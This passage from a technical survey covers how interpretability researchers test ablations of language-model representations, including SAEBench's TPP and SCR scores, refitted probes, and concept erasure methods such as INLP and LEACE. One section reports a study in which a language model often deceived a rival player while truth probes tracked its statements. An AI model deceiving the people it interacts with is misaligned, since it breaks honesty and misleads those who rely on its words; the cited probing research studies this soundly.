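2. For each class, give every latent a score and select the N latents with the highest scores. SAEBench tries values of N from 5 to 500 and bases its main results on 20.
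3. Set the selected latents to zero, keeping the SAE's reconstruction error in place, and measure the accuracy of all the frozen probes.
4. Subtract the mean off-target drop from the mean on-target drop.

The score in step 2 is

I(a) = (w·dₐ) × (mean value of latent a on the class − its mean value on other texts),

where w is the probe's weight vector and dₐ is the latent's direction. A latent scores highly if it is more active on the class than elsewhere and its direction raises the probe's score. The final result is

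TPP = mean of D(i,i) over all i − mean of D(i,j) over all i ≠ j.

In the invented example, the mean on-target drop is (46 + 35 + 35)/3 = 38.7 points and the mean off-target drop is (1 + 0 + 1 + 12 + 0 + 6)/6 = 3.3 points, so TPP is 35.3 points, or 0.353. The formula printed in the SAEBench paper reverses the differences, which would make good scores negative, but the published scores are positive. The formula printed in the 2024 paper has a maximum in place of each mean.

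Karvonen and colleagues intend the score to reward completeness, meaning that a few latents capture the whole concept, and isolation, meaning that different concepts use different latents. They prefer zeroing latents to steering, which pushes a state along a latent's direction, because steering with one or two latents can change behaviour even when the concept is spread over many others. Zeroing removes the concept's influence only if the researcher has found all of its latents.

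A single average can't show where isolation fails. If all 20 points of off-target damage in the example fell on the brightness probe when the colour unit was removed, TPP would still be 35.3. The classes also make small off-target drops easy to get, because a biography belongs to only one profession, whereas an object has both a colour and a shape. Suppose half of the accountant probe's test texts describe accountants and the rest are an even mix of the other four professions. Architects then make up an eighth of the test set, so removing latents that are active only on architects can lower the accountant probe's accuracy by at most 12.5 points, however heavily it relies on them, while removing latents that are active only on accountants can lower it by 50.

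### Spurious correlation removal

Spurious correlation removal (SCR), also part of SAEBench, uses a single off-diagonal entry of the matrix and looks for an improvement. The researcher trains a probe on biographies of male professors and female nurses only, so that it can use either gender or profession to tell the two groups apart. The researcher then removes the latents most closely tied to gender and tests the probe on a balanced set with all four combinations. If those latents carry gender and nothing else, the probe should become better at recognising professions. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the ablation achieves:

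SCR = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased probe − accuracy before).

On Pythia-70M, a small language model, the biased probe's answers matched gender for 77 per cent of the balanced set and profession for 72 per cent. Removing gender latents with the best SAE lowered the match with gender to 52 per cent and raised the match with profession to 91 per cent. On Gemma 2 2B the biased probe relied mostly on profession, so Karvonen and colleagues removed profession latents instead. The probe's accuracy on gender then rose from 64 to 83 per cent.

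SCR automates an earlier method called SHIFT, in which a person chose the latents to remove. An Alignment Forum post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, mainly criticizes the dataset of biographies. A single "he" or "she" often reveals the gender in these texts, so separating gender from profession may be easier than separating two concepts that both depend on the meaning of a whole passage.

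### What a same-site probe can test

The interpretation of a drop in probe accuracy depends on which layer the probe reads. A same-site probe reads the ablated layer, while a downstream probe reads a later layer that the network has computed from the ablated state.

For a linear same-site probe, simple arithmetic gives the effect of an ablation. The probe's score is s = w·h + b, and removing latent i changes the state to h − fᵢdᵢ, so the new score is

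s′ = s − fᵢ(w·dᵢ).

Removing a latent changes the probe's score by subtracting the latent's value times the dot product of the probe's weights and the latent's direction. This dot product is the same for every input. In the earlier example, two latents with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and values 2 and 1 produce the state (2.6, 0.8). A probe with w = (1, −0.5) and b = −1 gives this state a score of 1.2. Removing the first latent subtracts 2 × 1, which lowers the score to −0.8 and flips the probe's answer. The answer stays the same if the second latent is removed instead, because this subtracts only 1 × 0.2 and leaves a score of 1.0.

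This calculation does not use the later layers. A researcher could replace them with random weights, or delete them, and every entry of the matrix would stay the same. A same-site matrix therefore shows how the factors line up with the probes' weights. It can establish that a factor is causally necessary for a probe, but only because the probe's weights overlap with the factor. It gives no evidence that the network uses the factor.

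TPP also selects latents by the quantity that produces the drop. Averaged over texts, the gap between a probe's scores for its own class and for the others is the sum of I(a) over all latents, plus a term from the reconstruction error. Removing the latents with the largest I(a) therefore shrinks the gap by exactly the sum of their I(a) values. Since this guarantees some damage to the target probe, the informative results are how few latents are needed to cause it and how much their removal damages the other probes.

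Published descriptions of TPP differ on what its probes take as input. Karvonen and colleagues train them on the network's activations and note that scoring needs only the SAE and stored activations, not further runs of the network. The 2024 paper likewise applies the probe directly to the SAE's output. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) instead describes probes trained on the SAE's latents. Both versions are same-site, because zeroing latent i changes a linear probe's score by a fixed multiple of fᵢ whether the probe is applied to activations or latents.

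One of Chanin's own experiments supports the SAEBench description. He shuffled an SAE's directions, so that each latent kept its values but was given another latent's direction. Probes on the latents don't use the directions, so the shuffle could not have affected them, but the TPP score with 10 latents fell from 0.046 to 0.004. The TPP scores were noisy, but the SCR score, which is computed by mostly the same procedure, fell clearly, from 0.208 to −0.002.

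A comparison in the SAEBench paper shows that TPP depends little on what a network does. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on the language model Pythia-1B and on a copy of it with random weights, and the SAEs from the random copy got higher TPP scores. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because probes on the random network start from a lower accuracy, which makes the scores hard to compare. Even so, a network with random weights has learned nothing about professions, so a high TPP score cannot be evidence that a network has learned to use them.

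With a downstream probe, the score is w·F(h) + b, where F stands for the layers between the ablation and the probe. The effect of an ablation now depends on how those layers respond, and it can differ from one input to the next. But even a downstream probe may respond partly to a plain copy of the factor. In a transformer, the residual stream carries h forward, so F(h) = h + G(h), where G(h) is everything the intermediate layers add. Removing latent i lowers the downstream score by

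fᵢ(w·dᵢ) + w·(G(h) − G(h′)).

The first term repeats the same-site effect, which the stream carries forward unprocessed. Only the second term reflects the network's computation, so a researcher who wants to know whether later layers use the factor should report that term separately.

Another SAEBench measure, RAVEL, avoids the problem by using the network's own answers as the readout. It overwrites some of the latents for the word "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo" and runs the model on incomplete sentences about Paris. Ideally, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The change of country corresponds to a diagonal entry of the matrix, and the unchanged language to an off-diagonal one. Running the network is slow, however. On the same hardware, RAVEL took 45 minutes per SAE and TPP took 2.

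### How far probe weights miss the network's response

Tiwari and colleagues' truth probe showed that the latents most aligned with a probe are not always the ones that matter most to the model's answers. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, measured this mismatch in four model-SAE pairs built on GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Their probes predict the log-probability of the model's answer from the strength of a single latent's direction at the last token. Multiplying a probe's coefficient by the size of an intervention gives the change in log-probability that the probe implies.

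They compared this with a prediction from the network's gradient, which describes how the output responds to a very small change in the state. For an intervention that changes the state by Δ(h), the predicted average effect is

α = E[Δ(h)·∇F(h)],

where F(h) is now the log-probability of the answer. For the removal of latent i, Δ(h) is −fᵢdᵢ. The prediction then has the same form as the same-site formula, with the network's gradient in place of the probe's weights.

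The probe's predictions were typically tens to hundreds of times larger than the gradient's. When Guo and colleagues pushed states a small distance along a latent's direction, the output changed about as much as the gradient predicted. For latents chosen for their large probe coefficients, the median coefficient was more than a hundred times the actual change in output. These ratios come from pushing states along a direction, not from removing latents.

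When ablating a single latent changed the output, the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer became more or less likely in 91 to 97 per cent of cases. The probe did so in only 17 to 35 per cent, which is worse than chance, probably in part because a probe on the last token predicts no change when a latent is active only at earlier tokens.

In one example, Gemma 2 9B assigned a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical method ranked the latents by how strongly they were associated with the answer. Removing the top-ranked latent changed the state four times as much as removing the one ranked 23rd, but it barely changed the probability, while removing the 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example afterwards as an illustration.

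They prove that the gap between the two predictions is the sum of three parts. The first arises because a linear probe fits a single slope across all prompts, while the network's sensitivity varies from state to state. The second arises because the probe's slope for a latent also reflects the effects of anything that varies with it. For example, if two latents always rise together and the network uses only the second, a probe on the first can predict the output perfectly, yet removing the first changes nothing. The third arises only when the size of the intervention varies between prompts, as it does in an ablation. If the network is most sensitive on the prompts where the latent is strongest, multiplying average size by average sensitivity gives the wrong answer.

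The exact ratios depend on the setting. Guo and colleagues fitted probes within groups of at most eleven similar prompts, so the observed states varied along no more than ten dimensions, and the interventions moved the states almost entirely outside those dimensions. TPP's probes are fitted on thousands of texts and predict a label rather than the model's output, so the error there may be much smaller or larger. The practical result depends less on these details. On new prompts, removing sets of latents chosen by gradient changed the output more than removing sets chosen by correlation or probe coefficient.

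### How reliable the scores are

Chanin tested whether TPP, SCR and four other SAEBench measures can tell good SAEs from bad ones. He scored one SAE five times with different random seeds, so any spread had to come from the measure itself. He also followed four SAEs for Gemma 2 2B through training on 1.5 billion tokens, on the assumption that a useful score should rise as an SAE improves. Finally, he trained 35 SAEs on synthetic data made from 16,384 known directions, where he could compute how closely each SAE's directions matched the true ones. The results for TPP depended heavily on how many latents he removed:

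| Latents removed | Mean TPP | Noise, as a share of the mean | Change per billion training tokens | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.025 | 39% | +0.010 to +0.039 | −0.03 |
| 100 | 0.157 | 14% | −0.056 to −0.028 | +0.46 |
| 500 | 0.345 | 2.8% | −0.062 to −0.026 | +0.60 |

With 10 latents, the mean gap between on-target and off-target damage was only 2.5 percentage points. By Chanin's formula, two SAEs scored once each would need to differ by about 0.039 for the difference to be reliable, which is more than the average score. Noise at this setting was lower on the other models he tried, at 14 per cent for GPT-2 small and 18 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B.

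Removing more latents reduces the relative noise, but with 50 or more removed, the scores fell during training for all four SAEs. This conflicts with the 2024 paper, in which the average TPP score rose during training. The difference may come from the length of the runs, because Karvonen and colleagues stopped at 200 million tokens, whereas Chanin trained for 1.5 billion and calculated his slopes only after the first 100 million.

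A falling score doesn't prove that the measure is wrong, since longer training could make an SAE worse at separating concepts. One known cause is that a broad latent splits into several narrower ones. But splitting should lower scores the most when only a few latents are removed, and Chanin found that scores rose in that case.

In the synthetic test, TPP with 10 latents did not correlate with how well an SAE had recovered the true directions. With 500 latents the correlation was 0.60, but it was higher, at 0.71, on control tasks about rare features that the SAEs had no room to learn. A score that tracks recovery for the right reason should not correlate with it on those tasks. SCR's correlation with recovery was 0.65 with 10 latents but −0.64 with 500. Even with 10 latents, SCR ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true directions, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends against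 using either measure to compare SAEs.

Some of Chanin's evidence favors TPP. The 2024 paper had found that an untrained SAE scored fairly well, and suggested that this was because about 9,000 of its latents were active at once. When Chanin gave a random SAE the same number of active latents as a trained one, about 125, its TPP score was only 0.002. TPP also did better on three variants of his synthetic data, where scores with 10 latents had correlations of 0.65 to 0.77 with true quality, compared with 0.18 in the matching analysis of the original data. But each variant had only nine SAEs, including three deliberately broken ones and the perfect one, which makes a positive correlation easier to get.

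The audit is also limited because its training results come from a single language model and each of the four SAEs had only one training run. In a second experiment, with three runs for each of four similar SAEs, the SAE with the highest TPP score was different in every run, whether TPP used 10, 20 or 100 latents.

These findings concern the use of TPP to rank SAEs, where the differences of interest are often only a few points. The standard deviation between seeds was about 1 to 2 points for 10 or more latents, so on-target drops of 35 points, like those in the invented matrix, would be far larger than that noise.

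## Refitting the probe: is the information gone or only unreadable?

When a frozen probe fails after an ablation, the variable may be gone from the state, or it may still be there in a form the old probe cannot read. If the probe is linear and reads from the ablated site, removing its own direction guarantees failure, because it then gives the same answer for every input, however much information about the variable remains in the rest of the state.

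Frozen probes can fail even when nobody has removed anything from the network. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), frozen probes on networks with random weights scored 20.6 to 28.9 per cent on new text with numbered sentences, and 11.1 to 12.2 per cent on the same text without the numbers.

Researchers refit the probe to find out whether the information is still there after ablation. They run the ablated network on the training inputs, store the states h′, and train a new probe on them with the same labels and settings as the original probe. Then they test both probes on ablated states from held-out inputs.

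| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | What the result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | The ablation destroyed the form that the old probe read, but left information that a new probe can read | Whether the network uses what is left |
| Fails | Fails | Probes of this kind, trained this way, cannot read the variable from the ablated states | Whether a different or better-trained probe could |
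| Succeeds | Succeeds | The variable is still readable in its old form | Whether the ablation removed anything the network needs |
| Succeeds | Fails | Something went wrong in the refitting, because the old probe shows that a working readout exists | Whether the information is fully intact |

If both probes fail, poor training may be the cause. Jiang found that a badly chosen penalty on large weights lowered a probe's accuracy at one layer from 97.8 to 41.8 per cent, without any ablation. A researcher should therefore check that the same training procedure succeeds on intact states. The result also depends on the type of probe. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested states after erasure with several nonlinear probes. On one dataset, where guessing would score 50.1 per cent, a four-layer network recovered the erased variable with 52.9 per cent accuracy and a nearest-neighbour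 classifier with 57.3 per cent.

### Two copies of one variable

Jiang uses a two-unit example to show how a frozen probe can fail while a refitted one succeeds. Suppose a layer stores a binary variable y twice, so that h = (y, y), and the probe reads only the first unit. Projecting out the probe's direction gives h′ = (0, y). The frozen probe now gives the same output for every input, but a refitted probe can read y perfectly from the second unit.

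The ablation has not removed y from the layer, but whether the network still works depends on which copy its later layers use. It fails if they use the first copy, even though the new probe succeeds, and keeps working if they use the second.

The example depends on the probe giving no weight to one of two identical copies. Jiang's probes would spread the weight evenly, because they penalise the sum of squared weights. Weights of (1, 1) give the same scores as (2, 0) on these states, but their squares add up to 2 instead of 4. The probe's direction would then be (0.71, 0.71), and projecting it out of (y, y) would leave (0, 0), so the ablation would remove both copies.

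The example becomes more realistic if one copy is noisier than the other. Suppose each unit holds y, which is +1 or −1, plus independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the first unit and 0.3 in the second. The best linear probe weights each unit in inverse proportion to its noise variance, so the first counts nine times as much as the second. After the researcher projects out this direction, a new probe can still be right 99.8 per cent of the time. If both units had equal noise, the new probe would be at chance.

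More generally, let δ be the difference between the average state for one value of y and the average state for the other. Projecting out w changes this difference to

δ′ = δ − (δ·w)w,

which is zero only if w points along δ. A probe's direction usually does not, because fitting also takes into account how noisy each direction is. Some difference between the averages then remains for a new linear probe to use.

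A refit can also succeed without a second copy of the variable. The new probe may be reading a correlated variable instead, as with the brightness unit in the shapes and colours example.

### Jiang's refitting experiment

Jiang's experiment, published in June 2026, used three tasks in which a network has to update its answer after every symbol:

- **Parity:** say whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. There are two possible answers.
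- **Permutations:** follow a series of rearrangements of three objects and give the overall rearrangement. There are six possible answers.
- **Brackets:** say how deeply the current position is nested, from 0 to 10. There are eleven possible answers.

For each task, Jiang trained a transformer, two versions of Mamba, and two older recurrent designs, an LSTM and a GRU. All had four layers and, in the main comparison, 128 units per layer. Jiang trained each of the 15 combinations of task and architecture four times, producing 60 networks.

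Refitting restored the probes' accuracy almost completely. For the bracket transformer's first layer, accuracy was 1.000 both before the ablation and after refitting. For the last layer of a parity Mamba, it was 0.987 before and 0.988 after. After one direction was removed, new probes came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of the 60 networks. The two exceptions were parity Mambas, and only one of them missed by a large margin.

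Memorisation probably does not explain these scores. When Jiang shuffled the labels between sequences and trained control probes on intact states, parity accuracy stayed between 49.8 and 50.2 per cent.

Recovery after removing one direction is unsurprising, though, when there are more than two possible answers. A linear probe for eleven depths can use ten dimensions, so removing one leaves the old probe up to nine others. Jiang therefore also removed the probe's entire row space, which contains every direction that affects its choice between answers and has ten dimensions for brackets and five for permutations. The old probe then gives the same answer for every input, but refitted probes still recovered their original accuracy. For parity, the row space has only one dimension, so this test repeats the first.

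The bracket task may help explain the recovery. Nesting depth is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. A new linear probe can therefore compute depth from any part of the state that keeps those counts, even if the network has no second copy of the depth.

### What a drop in the network's accuracy still shows

Jiang concludes that the size of the drop in the network's accuracy after such an ablation doesn't show whether the network needed the variable. The variable was still readable from the layer, so the experiment never tested the network without it. Jiang proposes removing directions until no linear probe can read the variable, and then measuring the network's accuracy.

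The last layer of a network gives particularly clear evidence that a small drop after ablation doesn't mean the network can do without the variable. Jiang fine-tuned a pretrained 24-layer Mamba on the bracket task. At the last layer, a probe read the depth with 99.0 per cent accuracy, but ablating its direction lowered the network's above-chance accuracy by only 0.7 per cent. Only a normalisation step and the output layer follow, so the network has to get the depth from this state. It therefore needed the variable, but a single direction held too small a part of it for ablation to have much effect. Four layers earlier, ablating the direction of that layer's probe lowered above-chance accuracy by 46 per cent.

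A large drop in accuracy is more informative than Jiang's conclusion might suggest, because it can show that the network, with its present weights, depends on the ablated direction. This is a narrower claim than dependence on the variable, but it fits the definition of causal necessity. Jiang's controls support the narrower claim, since across 32 combinations of network and task, ablating random directions of similar variance never lowered above-chance accuracy by more than 0.4 per cent on average.

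If the network fails after ablation but a new linear probe succeeds on the same states, the later layers are not making full use of information that a simple classifier can read. The network depends on one particular form of the variable, and the surviving form cannot replace it without further training. This dependence may matter to researchers who want to explain how a network currently works.

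Even the narrower claim needs a control at each layer. At 22 of the 24 layers in the pretrained Mamba fine-tuned on parity, removing the probe's direction did no more damage than removing a random direction.

The size of the contrast between tasks is less certain than the argument. Jiang reports that removing one direction lowered accuracy by close to a third in the bracket networks and by at most 4.9 per cent in the parity and permutation networks. But an appendix gives drops of 19 per cent for a Mamba and 32 per cent for a transformer, both trained on parity.

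### When the new probe reads something else

A refitted probe can differ from the old one because the states have changed or because training has settled on a different readout. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows how large the second effect can be. In this study, a language model dealt with an ally or a rival and often deceived the rival. The researchers trained probes for truth on the ally trials only. They froze one probe from a reference prompt and trained a new probe for each of 14 other prompts.

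For one of these prompts, both probes classified held-out ally trials perfectly. On the rival trials, the frozen probe scored 0.986 and the new one 0.080, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of true above false and 0.5 is chance. The new probe had apparently learned something that matched truth in the ally trials but was reversed in the rival trials. Both probes were tested on the same states, so the difference came entirely from the fitting. *The Truth Was Never Gone* warns that a frozen direction is not automatically the better measurement.

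A probe refitted after an ablation can likewise rely on a substitute for the original variable. If the new probe scores well on inputs like those it was trained on, the states contain something that predicts the label on such inputs. To find out whether that is the original variable, the researcher has to test the probe on inputs where the likely substitutes no longer predict the label.

The result also depends on the layer measured. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) projected out a direction that distinguished memorised text in Pythia-70M. The signal's strength fell from 0.643 to 0.161 at the ablated layer but partly recovered two layers later. Unless some path bypassed the ablation, the ablated state must have kept some of the signal in a form that the measurement at that layer largely missed. The model also kept reciting the memorised text, so the removed direction was not what produced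 the recitation.

### Removing whole blocks from models for tables

In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) compared frozen and refitted probes after removing much larger parts. Their models predict labels for a table's unlabeled rows from its labeled ones, without being trained on that table. The researchers disabled whole blocks or large components of them, rather than factors that supposedly carry one variable, so their results concern what a block contributes to the network's computation.

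TabPFNv2 has twelve blocks, numbered from 0. Biloš and colleagues disabled the feed-forward part of one block at a time and read the row's class after block 9. These are the probe accuracies in per cent:

| Block disabled | Frozen probe (49 datasets) | Refitted probe (11 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0 | 90.7 |
| Block 0 | 40.4 | 42.6 |
| Block 9 | 45.1 | 84.4 |

Biloš and colleagues interpret both blocks as formatting information. In their account, block 0 sets up a coordinate frame that later layers rely on, and block 9 arranges the class information in the form the model's readout requires. The figures for block 9 fit this account well, since disabling it lowered the frozen probe's score by 32.9 points and the refitted probe's by only 6.3. The two columns come from different sets of tables, so the comparison is only approximate.

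The evidence is weak for block 0. The refitted probe lost 48.1 points, more than the frozen probe's 37.6. The paper describes the refitted probe's remaining accuracy of 42.6 per cent as above chance, but always guessing the most common class would score 50 per cent on average over the 49 datasets. That average may be different for the 11 datasets.

The architecture gives a better reason to think that the class information survives. The feed-forward part of block 0 computes its output from the running state and adds it to that state. Disabling it leaves the original state, which contains all the information the feed-forward part received. A failed refit after block 9 would then mean that the later blocks no longer make the class easy to read.

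For the second model, TabICLv2, Biloš and colleagues tested frozen and refitted probes on the same 49 datasets. This model first uses three column blocks to process the table's columns, and the third turns each row into a single vector. After a further stage that mixes information within rows, twelve more blocks compare the rows with one another. The accuracies, again in per cent, are:

| Column block disabled | Model's own answers | Frozen probe before the twelve blocks | Refitted probe before the twelve blocks | Frozen probe after them | Refitted probe after them |
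|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 81.2 | 81.2 | 85.9 | 85.9 |
| First | 83.6 | 58.3 | 78.7 | 82.7 | 82.4 |
| Second | 84.9 | 65.5 | 80.6 | 84.3 | 84.3 |
| Third | 58.3 | 55.5 | 75.2 | 70.4 | 60.2 |

Disabling the third column block lowered the model's accuracy by 28 points, but a refitted probe placed before the twelve blocks lost only 6. Most of the linearly readable class information was still available, but the rest of the model did not use it. This is the study's strongest support for the idea that a block can matter because of the format it sets.

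Disabling the first column block lowered the frozen probe's accuracy almost as much, to 58.3 per cent, but the model's own accuracy fell by less than 3 points. The twelve later blocks could handle a change of format that the frozen probe could not. A frozen probe is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the network's own answers, even though neither has had a chance to adapt to the ablation.

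When the third column block is disabled, the order of the probes reverses after the twelve blocks, with the frozen probe scoring 70.4 per cent and the refitted probe 60.2 per cent. Biloš and colleagues take the refitted probe's score as a sign that the late states no longer separate the classes linearly. But the frozen probe is also linear and was tested on the same states, so a linear readout that scores at least 70.4 per cent exists, and refitting failed to find it. One possible cause is that the model adds the known labels to the labelled rows before the twelve blocks. A new probe trained on those rows may learn to read the added labels, which the test rows lack.

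A refitted probe may lose accuracy only because the information has become harder for a linear classifier to read. With the third column block disabled, the refitted probe's 6-point loss therefore can't be taken as the amount of missing information, nor its lead of about 20 points over the frozen probe as the amount of reformatting. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) rejects this reading for a similar comparison. As a language model went through further training on coding tasks, a frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while probes refitted at each stage fell only to 0.792. The gap shows that the old probe had become less compatible with the model, but not how much of the change was a rotation of the states and how much was a loss of information.

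### Completeness and selectivity

Canby and colleagues judge an intervention by its completeness, which is how thoroughly it changes the target property, and its selectivity, which is how little it changes other properties. In the matrix of ablations and probes, completeness corresponds roughly to the diagonal entries and selectivity to the off-diagonal ones, but both measures use the probes' full probabilities instead of accuracy. Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" for a different measure, and Karvonen and colleagues do the same with "completeness".

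The readouts are validation probes. Canby and colleagues train them only on intact states, so they are frozen probes. They use different data than they used for the probes that guide the intervention, and select it so that the target property and the other property are independent.

After a property has been removed, an ideal validation probe should give all k of its possible values the same probability. If P̂ is the probe's actual output and U is the uniform distribution, the completeness of a removal is

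c = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) × δ(P̂, U),

where δ is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Some interventions instead replace the property's value with another, such as plural for singular. For these, c = 1 − δ(P̂, P*), where P* gives the new value a probability of 1.

Selectivity compares a probe for another property before and after the intervention:

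s = 1 − δ(P̂ₒ, Pₒ) / m,

where Pₒ is its output before, P̂ₒ is its output after, and m is the largest change possible from Pₒ. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, 2cs / (c + s), which is low if either score is low.

Suppose the target probe still assigns a probability of 90 per cent to singular and 10 per cent to plural after a removal. The distance from an even split is 0.4, so completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the probe for the other property moves from 80 and 20 per cent to 60 and 40, the distance is 0.2 and m is 0.8, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. Reliability is then about 0.32.

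Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door", where the model has to choose between "locks" and "lock". The target property was the number of the subject ("boy"), and the other property was the number of the noun just before the gap ("keys"). These are the scores of four of the methods at BERT's last layer, each at the setting with the highest reliability:

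| Method | Change to the state | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Reverses the property along the directions of several linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Shifts every unit slightly so that a nonlinear probe gives the opposite answer | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Removes the directions of several linear probes | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes a small subspace chosen to defeat linear probes | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

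Making an intervention stronger generally raised its completeness and lowered its selectivity. FGSM and two similar nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. More reliable interventions also tended to do more damage to BERT's choice of verb.

AlterRep and INLP use the same probes, so the choice of directions cannot explain why they differ in completeness. Canby and colleagues suggest that the problem is removal itself. The subject of an English sentence can be plural instead of singular, but it must have a number. The states after a removal therefore correspond to no real input and are unlike anything the validation probes were trained on.

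A low completeness score therefore does not prove that information remains. Suppose a removal leaves every sentence with the same state. A frozen probe may still give that state a 90 per cent chance of being singular, and completeness would again be 0.2, but a refitted probe would do no better than guessing the most common value. Completeness can also be high when the information remains. In the example with two copies of y, a frozen probe that reads only the first copy could give an even split after the ablation, for a completeness of 1, while a new probe reads y perfectly from the second.

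Canby and colleagues note that the completeness formula needs a different target for a retrained probe: the overall frequency of each value, not an even split. With no information left, a refitted probe learns how common each value is. About 70 per cent of the subjects in the test set were singular, so a probe that always gave singular a probability of 70 per cent would have a completeness of only 0.6 against an even split, even after a perfect removal.

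They use frozen probes because they want to explain the model as it stands. Completeness is therefore a reasonable measure of how an intervention affects a readout trained on the intact network, but the results for TabICLv2's first column block show that later layers can respond very differently from that readout.

Canby and colleagues also changed their comparison of methods before publication. The abstract of an earlier version described removal methods as far less reliable than methods that substitute another value. The abstract of the December 2025 conference version omits this and instead reports that nonlinear interventions were almost always more reliable than linear ones.

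## Erasing every readable copy and measuring the network's behaviour

If a new probe can still read a variable after an ablation, the ablation left a readable copy behind. A researcher can remove that copy too, train another probe, and repeat until new probes fail. Removing every direction from which a given family of probes can read a variable is called erasure. The network's accuracy after erasure shows how well it performs without any copy those probes can read. Almost all of this work uses linear probes.

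### Removing one direction after another

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, turned the idea into an algorithm called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear probe for the variable on the stored states.
2. Subtract from every state its projection onto the probe's weight vectors, so that the probe gives the same answer for every input.
3. Train a new probe on the altered states and subtract its directions as well.
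4. Repeat step 3 until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.

Each new probe trains on states that lack the earlier directions, so its directions are perpendicular to the earlier ones. The researcher can therefore combine all the rounds into one projection matrix P and apply h′ = Ph inside the running network. Each round removes one dimension if the variable has two values, and up to K dimensions if it has K values.

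Ravfogel and colleagues first used INLP to remove gender from word vectors. Before erasure, a linear classifier distinguished male-associated words from female-associated ones perfectly. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3 per cent, but a small neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0 per cent.

### Erasing in one step

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) showed that erasure against linear probes doesn't require training any probes. It proves that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if the average state is the same for every value of the variable. The "if" direction holds because, for a convex loss such as the cross-entropy loss used to train most probes, a linear probe's average loss on a class is never lower than its loss at the class's average state. If all classes share one average state, the probe can do no better than if it received that state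 for every input, in which case its guess would be constant.

To erase a variable, it is therefore enough to make the class averages equal. Many transformations do this, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the states least, measured by the mean squared change. It centres the states, rescales them so that all directions have equal variance, finds the part that correlates with the variable, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it. For a variable with two values, the result is

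h′ = h − δ × (δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ),

where μ is the average state, Σ is the covariance matrix of the states and δ is the difference between the two class averages. The fraction measures how much of δ to subtract, and it gives more weight to less noisy units.

In the earlier example of two noisy copies of y, where the noise had standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3, projecting out the probe's direction left y readable. LEACE instead computes

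h′ = h − (0.9h₁ + 0.1h₂) × (1, 1).

Substituting h₁ = y + n₁ and h₂ = y + n₂ gives h′ = (n₁ − n₂) × (0.1, −0.9), which contains only noise. An ordinary projection along (1, 1) would also remove y, but with a mean squared change of 2.05 instead of 2.02.

For a variable with K values, LEACE removes at most K − 1 dimensions. When Belrose and colleagues used it to erase 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT's states, it removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, and a new probe could still predict the tags better than chance.

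Mean projection, a simpler method, projects out the differences between class averages directly. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared a single mean projection with 35 rounds of INLP for removing gender from word vectors. The two were about equally effective against linear classifiers, but mean projection changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours.

### What erasure leaves behind and what it damages

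LEACE's guarantee covers a probe's average loss but not its accuracy. Suppose a unit takes the values −3, 1, 1 and 1 for red objects and 3, −1, −1 and −1 for green ones. The average is zero for both colours, so LEACE would leave the unit unchanged, yet the rule "positive means red" is right 75 per cent of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC, which measures how often a score ranks a member of one class above a member of the other.

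The guarantee also applies only to the data as a whole. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that gender may be unreadable across a set of biographies but readable among the nurses alone. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's vectors for biographies and measured the difference between a profession classifier's success rates for men and women. The difference fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when they refitted the classifier on the erased vectors, which suggests that gender was still readable within professions.

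Linear erasure can also miss nonlinear encodings, which is a larger gap. Suppose one unit holds a random sign s and another holds s × y. Both units average zero for either value of y, so a linear probe fitted in the usual way learns nothing about y. But multiplying the two units gives y, and later layers can compute such products. A network that keeps working after linear erasure may therefore still be using the variable. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless the researcher knows in detail how the data arose. Earlier nonlinear erasers blocked the kind of classifier they were fitted against but not other kinds.

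Erasure can also remove too much. Suppose a colour unit c and a brightness unit b each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.6. Erasing colour with LEACE sets the colour unit to zero and changes the brightness unit to b − 0.6c, which has only 64 per cent of its original variance. If the network then fails, it may have needed the lost part of brightness rather than colour. No eraser of this kind can avoid the problem entirely, because the part of brightness that predicts colour is a readable copy of colour.

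### Amnesic probing

Elazar and colleagues were the first to measure how this kind of erasure affects a network's own output. They used INLP to erase six linguistic properties, one at a time, from the states that BERT passes to its word-prediction layer, and then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. They ran INLP until a new probe's accuracy was within one percentage point of the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

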